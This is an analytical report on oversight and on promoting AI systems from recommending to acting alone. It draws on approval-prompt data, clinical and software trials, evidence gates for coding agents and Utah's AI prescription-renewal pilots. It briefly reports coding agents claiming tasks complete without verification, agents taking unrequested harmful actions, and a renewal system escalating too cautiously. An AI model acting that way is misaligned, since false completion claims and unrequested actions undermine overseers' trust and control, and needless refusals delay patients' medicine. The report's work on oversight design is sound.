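People look for ways around approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A strict approval rule can therefore leave many actions unreviewed. A retailer's clerks may not be able to turn off the prompts, but they can still approve actions without reading them.

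The retailer may also drop other safeguards because it believes a person is checking. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, argues in its guidance that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. That is true if the retailer raises the £50 cap because it trusts the clerk's approval, but if it keeps its other limits in place, a clerk who catches 14% of errors is still better than no clerk.

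Human approval can also displace a better automated check. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. These were clearly dangerous commands of a kind that the check was built to stop, so the result doesn't extend to mistakes that can be caught only with knowledge the software lacks.

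Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it said in an earlier post that the automated check does not replace careful human review of such changes.

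People can supervise a system without approving each action. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. The company interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the work, and argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. It acknowledges that experienced users may have harder tasks, and that the product's default settings affect the figures.

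Monitoring suits programming because a developer can test the code before releasing it. A refund leaves much less time to intervene because the payment is finished in seconds. For £20 refunds, the retailer is probably better off with automatic price checks, a daily cap and an audit sample than with a clerk who approves hundreds of payments. But approval is worth requiring for changes of bank details, because there are only five a day, an error can cost £20,000, and a clerk can phone the customer on the old number and learn something the system doesn't know. The retailer should still submit a false change now and then to check whether the clerk phones.

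## Whether outcomes improve

A retailer that processes refunds wants customers with valid claims to get the right amount quickly, at a cost it can afford, without paying people who have no claim. Letting an AI system issue refunds instead of only recommending them should improve that result, or at least save money without making it worse. Good scores on easier measures, such as the number of errors caught, don't show that it does either.

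### Four measures that can diverge

| Measure | What the retailer counts |
|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Cases in which the system and an experienced clerk reach the same decision |
| Task accuracy | Decisions that are correct under the refund policy |
| Throughput | Requests closed per day |
| Outcome | Customers with a valid claim who have the right sum within a week, and the cost in staff time, wrong payments and complaints |

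The system can agree with the clerks by repeating their mistakes, for example if both refund bundles at list price. It can also become more accurate with little effect on customers. Suppose an upgrade cuts its wrong decisions from 20 to 10 per 1,000, and clerks who approve each refund catch three quarters of the mistakes. The upgrade then cuts the errors that reach customers from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000.

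Throughput is probably the easiest of the four to raise without helping anyone. If the system decides in ten seconds but the customer still waits five days for payment while the warehouse inspects the returned kettle, the customer notices almost no difference. The system could also close more requests by refusing more of them, since a refusal needs no inspection and some of the customers it refuses will never write again.

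For advice to help, the person receiving it also has to understand it and be able to use it. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which asking AI about medical symptoms didn't help people make better decisions than other methods, such as an internet search.

### Comparing with the present arrangement

Many studies compare AI with no AI. A retailer considering a promotion already has the system, so it should compare acting alone with whatever it does now, which may be recommendation or approval. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as in these invented figures for 1,000 small refunds a day:

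| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Staff cost | Cost of errors at £35 each | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks without AI | 40 | £5,000 | £1,400 | 9 hours |
| Act with approval | 5 | £3,000 | £175 | 6 hours |
| Act alone, with a 5% audit | 20 | £150 | £700 | 1 minute |

Letting the AI act alone halves the errors and costs far less than using clerks who have no AI. Compared with the present approval step, it quadruples the errors, so 15 more customers a day get a wrong decision, but it saves £2,325 a day and gives nearly everyone an answer at once. That may well be a good trade for £35 refunds, but a trial that compared it only with "no AI" would have hidden the increase in errors over the present system.

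*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a way to compare people deciding alone, people deciding with AI advice, and AI deciding alone in one experiment. The researchers decide at random, case by case, whether the human decision maker sees the AI's recommendation, and the person always makes the final decision. The method still lets the researchers assess how the AI would have done alone. They applied it to a tool that scores defendants' risk before trial. A retailer could use the same method while its system still only recommends, although, like shadow running, it would miss errors that arise only when the system makes real payments.

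### Random assignment, stepped roll-outs and held-back groups

Randomising by case is the clearest way to measure how outcomes change when the system moves from recommending to executing. The software sends each eligible request at random either to the system acting alone or to a clerk for approval. Apart from chance, any difference in later complaints or disputed payments then comes from whether a clerk had to approve the request. Comparing this March with last March won't isolate that effect, because the products, customers and policy may have changed too.

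Online retailers can run such experiments on a large scale. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers experiments on seven uses of generative AI at one firm, including a customer-service chatbot, and measures their effect on sales. The firm randomised by consumer in six of the experiments, and the test of AI-written product descriptions covered almost 4.8 million people. Randomising by customer also makes sense for refunds, because someone with two requests could otherwise experience both arrangements.

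The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. If the error rate is 2% under one arrangement and 0.5% under the other, about 860 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2% and 1.5%, the retailer needs about 10,800 in each group for the same chance. It receives enough requests for both groups in only three weeks, but establishing the right answer to each one would take 1,800 hours at five minutes a case. Using outcomes that software already records, such as complaints, repeat messages and disputed payments, takes much less work.

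Randomising by case or customer misses effects on the whole team. If half the cases no longer need approval, clerks have more time to check the other half and may catch more errors, which would make approval look more effective than it was before the trial.

In a stepped roll-out, the retailer promotes the system for one team at a time and compares the promoted teams with those still waiting. The order should preferably be random, because managers would probably start with the keenest team. This design captures effects on the whole team. It also separates the effect of the promotion from that of the Christmas rush, because both groups go through Christmas. But with only six teams, one unusual team can distort the result.

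Neither design can show whether a benefit lasts once everyone has switched. To find out, the retailer can keep sending a random 5% of requests through approval after the promotion, as a held-back group. At 50 requests a day, the retailer would need weeks to notice a large change and months to notice a small one.

### Trials in medicine

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested one AI tool in two large studies. The tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can disregard it, so the tool only recommends.

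*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Several of the researchers work at Penda or at OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. AI graders found a larger improvement than the physicians did. Every clinician who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care. When Penda called the patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

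In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe a randomised trial, run from April to July 2025, with patients' recovery as the main outcome. They randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients, because a clinician who had learned something from the tool could still apply it to the next patient without the tool. Since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, they assumed a design effect of 1.5, which means that 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

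Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group the patient was in judged each case. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without.

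The same physicians gave better ratings to the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans, but patients' recovery didn't change detectably. One likely reason is that 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

Another possible reason is that clinicians often didn't take the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The trial can't support letting the system act without clinicians, because a clinician made every decision in both groups. The reviewers also rated 4% of the advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician could still reject it.

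In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, the AI used a risk score to send each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings for them. The AI was advising when it marked findings, but it took a limited action when it chose the number of readers. The trial is closer to a promotion than the Penda trial is, because the AI arrangement removed a human check from some cases and the researchers compared it with ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

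ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports earlier results of 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one.

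*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The protocol allowed a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. However, screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no more false alarms.

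Non-inferiority is a sensible test for many promotions, because the retailer mainly wants to save clerks' time without harming customers. It has to fix the margin before the trial, and the margin should depend on how serious the harm is. Twenty per cent more wrong £35 refunds might be acceptable, but 20% more thefts through changed bank details probably wouldn't be. Trials are least useful for rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Changes of bank details are also too rare for a trial.

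### Speed and output in software

Software researchers have measured speed and output in detail, and found that people judge their own speed badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The tools tested are now long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current ones. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to judge an AI system's promotion to executing tasks by asking staff whether it saves time.

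In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up study of 57 developers using newer tools, including agents. When allowed to use AI, the ten developers from the earlier study spent 18% less time on tasks and the 47 new ones spent 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the comparison. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

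A retailer has an advantage here because its clerks don't choose which requests arrive. It should still set up its comparison before staff start to depend on the system.

Greater speed may also produce less value than people expect. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts even those figures, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

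*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

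Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 451 started using AI at different times, much as in a stepped roll-out, and 113 never did. By comparing each developer's change in output with that of co-workers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, He and colleagues estimated in their main analysis that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Because developers chose when to start, this estimate is less certain than a randomised result. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

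The typical pull request got larger, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though the researchers had no measure of what the extra code was worth.

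*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains from AI beyond writing code, to software releases and app use. It used data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code, to agents that complete a task unattended. Together they raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of them in their first three months did not. The study wasn't randomised either, and it doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

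The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight (an assumption made only for this example), final output would be

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-assisted output and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even unlimited X raises it by only 26%. In the refund case, X might be the number of decisions and H the warehouse's capacity to inspect returns. A retailer with a backlog in the warehouse would gain more from another inspector than from a faster system.

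These studies differ in how much authority the AI had and in what the researchers compared it with:

| Study | What the AI did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | Advised clinicians | Clinicians without the tool |
| Gommers and colleagues | Chose one or two readers; advised on findings | Two radiologists without AI |
| Becker and colleagues; METR | Helped developers, who directed the work | The same developers with AI forbidden |
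| He and colleagues | Wrote code for developers; later also reviewed it | The same developers before adoption, and their colleagues |
| Demirer and colleagues | Ranged from suggesting code to completing tasks unattended | Similar developers a year earlier |

None of them compares a system acting alone with the same system acting with approval, so the retailer will have to run that comparison itself.

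### When models change faster than trials

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Suppliers replace AI models within months, so a trial may describe a model no longer in use. Agweyu and colleagues call their own result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. The problem is smaller for refunds, where most complaints and disputed payments arrive within weeks, but it takes longer to find out whether customers have stopped buying.

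One way to save time is to use a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the later outcome. Interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take many more years to count. For refunds, the retailer might use the share of customers who write again about the same claim within 14 days. It should define and measure this share the same way for every model so that it can compare them. It also needs evidence that past changes that reduced repeat messages also improved the outcome, since a correlation isn't enough. At Penda, physicians' ratings of the work improved without a detectable effect on recovery, though they would have seemed a natural surrogate for it. A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome when the system changes. For example, repeat messages would fall if a new version made it harder to reach a person.

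If the retailer permanently holds back 5% of requests for approval, it doesn't need to start a new trial for each model. At £3 a review, this costs £150 a day, and 50 customers a day wait hours instead of a minute. The reviews also keep clerks in practice. The retailer can pool results from several models to detect smaller differences, but only if the models behave similarly.

The retailer can also test the process instead of a particular model. The process would include the price rules, the refund limits, the escalation triggers, the audit, and a fixed test that every new model must pass before it handles real requests. Penda's tool would suit such a trial because its designers made its model easy to replace. The result applies to a later model only if models that pass the fixed test behave like the earlier ones in live use. A trial that continued through two or three replacements would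 give some evidence of that.

Researchers may also reuse part of an old trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes keeping earlier results where the old and new models agree, if certain conditions hold. In simulated breast-screening trials, this reduced the number of new participants by 46.6%. If a new refund model made the same decision as its predecessor on 95% of requests, the retailer could concentrate its new trial on the other 5%, provided its customers and policy hadn't changed. Reuse saves less effort when the two models disagree more often.

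## Deciding to grant more authority

Suppose the retailer now has evidence on all five assurances for one kind of request, refunds of up to £50 for damaged items. Clerks currently approve each refund, and someone has to decide whether the system may issue them without approval. If that person just judges whether the results look good enough, they will probably say yes, because the project team has spent months on the system and most sets of results contain something encouraging. The retailer can guard against this by setting the promotion rule before it has any results.

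### A promotion step by step

The rule should state the kind of action, the proposed level, the number of test cases, what counts as an error, the threshold for each assurance and who will decide. The retailer then gathers the evidence while the system works at its present level, where clerks can still stop a bad payment. The retailer would do better to draw 1,000 damaged-item requests at random from six weeks than to take the first 1,000, which would arrive in less than two days. Two days are unlikely to include a new product range or a time when half the clerks are on holiday.

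With invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Gate | Threshold fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable performance | At most 12 wrong decisions in 1,000 | 7 wrong |
| Independent check | A finance analyst marks 300 of the cases blind and finds no kind of error that the team missed | None found |
| Failure modes | Every known kind of error has a tested response | Faked photographs have none |
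| Escalation | Clerks catch at least 35 of 50 seeded errors | 40 caught |
| Outcomes | No more customers write again within 14 days than before the system began making payments | Slightly fewer |

One gate has failed, so the system's authority stays the same. The good results elsewhere don't make up for that failure, because the retailer can't tell from 993 correct decisions what the system would do if fraudsters started sending faked photographs.

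The retailer could still promote the system for claims that don't rest on a photograph, such as those where the courier has already reported the damage, but it would have to recount the errors for those claims alone. With at most 12 errors in 1,000 cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. If 600 of those cases involve no photograph and five of the 600 are wrong, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.8%, just inside the 2% limit. If the retailer dropped a group merely because it had a few more errors, the remaining results would look better than they should, and it would need fresh cases to confirm them.

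Requiring a system to pass every gate means that some deserving systems will be rejected. If a deserving system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent gates, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Using more test cases reduces this problem. Averaging the gates would also reduce it, but a system could then pass without a tested response to fraud.

The outcome gate is the hardest to meet in advance, because nobody can observe what happens to customers when the system acts alone until it has started doing so. Evidence from the current level can show only that nothing has gone wrong so far, so the rest of the evidence has to come after the promotion.

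Next, a named person, who should not be the project's manager, authorises the promotion for one kind of action and one version of the system, within stated limits and for a fixed period. This person should be free to refuse even when the system has passed every gate, for example because Christmas is two weeks away, but not to waive a gate it has failed.

At first, the system then acts alone on only a small share of requests. The retailer might choose a random 10% of eligible requests, or about 70 a day, which caps the possible loss at £3,500 a day and allows a randomised comparison with the other 90%. People check every completed case for the first few weeks. If the results stay good, the retailer raises the share in steps and reduces the checks to a random sample. The retailer should also specify in the rule, in advance, which results would mean that the system needs approval again.

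### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja give a formula for promotion in their Digital Apprentice framework, which assigns a system a separate tier for each skill. The system starts by observing, then drafts work that a person reviews in isolation, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The last three tiers correspond roughly to Recommend, Act with approval and Act alone. Moving from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorisation, and all later promotions use the same formula.

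The rule relies mainly on how often people correct the system. For a window W of consecutive outputs, let c(x) be 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 if not. The correction rate is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x)

A promotion then depends on three conditions:

- C1: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- C2: the correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling, ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
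- Q1: at least a set share of the outputs in the window reach a minimum quality score.

Q1 applies only if the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality. With H equal to 1 when a person has recorded an authorisation, the full rule is

Promote ⇔ C1 and C2 and (no scorer or Q1) and H = 1

So the system can't promote itself however good its figures are, and a manager can't promote it on enthusiasm alone.

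C1 doesn't work well, though, because it requires the correction rate to fall. A system that never needs corrections can't be promoted, since its rate can't fall below zero, while one that improves from 10% to 4% satisfies the condition. For a system with a constant correction rate of 2% and windows of 100 outputs, C1 holds about 40% of the time by chance. C2 tests whether the current error rate is low enough, which is mainly what the retailer needs to know.

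C2 compares the observed correction rate with the ceiling without allowing for chance. In a window of 50 outputs with no corrections, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The framework lets the organisation choose the window size and the ceiling. It also counts every correction equally, so correcting a clumsy greeting counts as much as correcting a payment to a thief. An organisation without a quality scorer has one fewer condition to meet, so promotion is easier when there is less independent evidence. The rule would be safer if C2 used an upper confidence bound, serious errors had a separate limit, and the independent check was compulsory.

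Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of written answers and did not test this rule. A Qwen model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including whether they were grounded in approved sources and gave a clear next step. Each arm had 40 to 60 prompts. The system averaged 0.717 when it could draw only on a collection of an expert's documents. Generating several answers and keeping the best raised this to 0.780, and combining answers with different strengths raised it to 0.803. The average was 0.957 after the researchers turned the expert's material into structured guidance on method and style.

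In the second arm, the researchers moved 40 requests to a new topic to imitate drift. The average score fell only to 0.930, but the score for a clear next step was only 0.770 and the score for staying within safe bounds was 0.870. When the system switched to combining several answers, the score for a clear next step recovered to 0.905 and the average to 0.957. These results support tracking each quality separately, since an alarm set on the average might never have gone off.

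The evidence has other weaknesses. The same judge model ranked the candidate answers and supplied the reported scores, so the answers it ranked highest would tend to be ones it had overrated. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that they used one collection of documents and report no confidence intervals, and they present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism. Nobody in the pilot promoted a skill, so whether the rule promotes the right systems remains untested.

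### Soei's evidence gates

A correction rate depends on how carefully people review. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes gates for coding agents that depend less on reviewers' care, because they test whether an independent check ran after the agent's last change. The gates treat the agent's own statement that a task is finished as only a claim.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
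|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a warning about unverified work |
| L2 | Hand back edits without approval of each step | Every claim verified or flagged, and no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several sessions that build on one another | At least 95% of completion claims verified, and file versions traced between sessions |
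| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | A signed history of each change, tests of whether tasks succeeded, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

The kind of evidence changes from level to level, whereas the Digital Apprentice applies one formula throughout. Changing the evidence seems right, because a new level creates new ways to fail. An agent that builds on another session's work can inherit its mistakes, and testing single sessions would not reveal this, however many went well. Likewise, once the refund system can issue payments, the retailer needs evidence about duplicate payments, which didn't matter while the system only recommended refunds.

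The two Intel researchers compared these gates with records of 45 real coding sessions. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim. Only 42.2% of the claims therefore had support. The proposed target is 95%, so this agent was far from L3.

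All the sessions came from one developer and one product, so the rates may be very different elsewhere. The developer may also have tested the code by hand, which the software couldn't detect. More importantly, the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S put this first on their list of improvements, and the gate can't support a promotion until someone fixes it. The targets are untested proposals. For refunds, the nightly reconciliation with the payment provider's records can serve as the equivalent gate, and it also shows whether the amount was right.

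### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has applied a staged rule to real patients through an AI system that renews prescriptions, run by the health technology company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for twelve months while it collects evidence, but patients keep their right to sue.

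A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a database of dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

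Press accounts differ on how the physicians' review works, but the terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the signed text despite its title:

| Phase | Cases covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
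| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is "Act with approval", and phases two and three are both "Act alone" with different amounts of auditing. So the important increase in authority comes after the first 250 patients, because from then on a wrong renewal can reach a patient before any physician sees it.

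Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That would be a much stricter test. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions, and each class would have to pass on its own results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires review of every decision. The state's policy office can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 the state still described phase two as physician review soon after each prescription.

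The agreement also names the measures for each phase but sets no pass marks. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A high approval rate isn't evidence of safety. Without a pass mark, the people judging the results can decide afterwards what was good enough.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, and the company's founders were on the study team. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence before deployment limited and criticised the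 lack of a planned independent evaluation.

### The first five months

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew and escalated the case, physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

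At these percentages, the AI recommends 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician accepts about 655 and queries 65. The second physician accepts about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither accepted. Because the second physician sees only the queried cases, this review can only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 655 and queried 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only 83% of the recommendations. The 97% helps show how much physicians differ among themselves, but the 91% is the better measure of agreement.

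Even the 91% figure has weaknesses. The physicians work with Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. They also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician might see nothing wrong in the record. To check for such omissions, another clinician would have to interview a sample of the patients again.

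The overly cautious escalations are also errors, because they delay medicine that patients need. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. It probably should, but the agreement rate for the cautious version wouldn't apply to the new one, because the extra approvals would come from the cases where the system's confidence had been lowest.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those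 measures for later phases. Checking safety first makes sense, but the state may have to approve phase two before it knows whether patients take their medicine more reliably.

### The Medical Board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

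The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that the pilot was in phase one, so a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state also said it had consulted medical professionals before the launch, that the system must show consistent safety before phase two, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks weren't met. It invited the board to review the data.

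This is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, provided the physicians review carefully. It doesn't answer the board's wider objection, which applies fully once the AI renews prescriptions before anyone reviews them. According to the reply, the system must be safe by then, but "consistent safety" doesn't specify a threshold.

The board's members proved useful critics. After public comments from them and members of the state's pharmacy board, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed in May to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For two blood thinners and an antiplatelet drug, it proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal and a visit with a physician at about 90 days. Any positive answer to the questions would go to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of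 service that denied liability for malpractice.

The agreement rate could hardly have led to these changes, because the list has about 190 drugs and 250 patients with one request each would provide little more than one case per drug. Someone with medical knowledge had to read the list and ask which drugs could kill a patient.

The office declined to require access to each patient's full medical record, partly because pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without one. Comparing the AI with ordinary practice instead of an ideal physician is fair. But the office acknowledged that past records matter most in chronic illness, and that a text conversation lacks other information that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor has. It chose to encourage patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, and to record why they decline.

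Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve every recommendation. So medicine's best-known plan to give an AI system more authority had not yet been carried out. The agreement's first term ran to 24 October, and the state could extend it once, for up to a year.

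Utah's later pilots have stricter or more specific rules. Nolla Health's app prescribes eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients, afterwards in weekly batches for the next 400, and then at least 10% each month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, which is defensible when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. A physician chosen by the Medical Board oversees the reviews. Two other new pilots need the regulator's written approval, not just a certain number of patients, before they reduce human oversight.

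### What 250 cases can show

Legion Health's agreement to renew psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants, sets numerical thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out. They must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. Whatever its agreement rate, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

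More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the rule allows four disagreements. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. The 95% upper confidence bound is the true rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. To find it for x disagreements in n independent cases, one solves

P(X ≤ x | n, p) = 0.05

for p, where X follows the binomial distribution. With x = 4 and n = 250, p is about 3.6%. A pass at "over 98%" therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that physicians would agree with more than about 96.4% of decisions. In the second stage, the rule allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the bound is about 1.6%.

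The same distribution gives the chance that a system passes each stage:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |

A system with a true rate of 3% is well above the first threshold but still passes the first stage about one time in eight. The second stage would almost certainly fail it, but by then it would have sent out about 30 contested prescriptions. The test also often rejects decent systems. One with a true rate of exactly 1% fails the second stage more than half the time, and a system needs a rate of about 0.5% to pass reliably.

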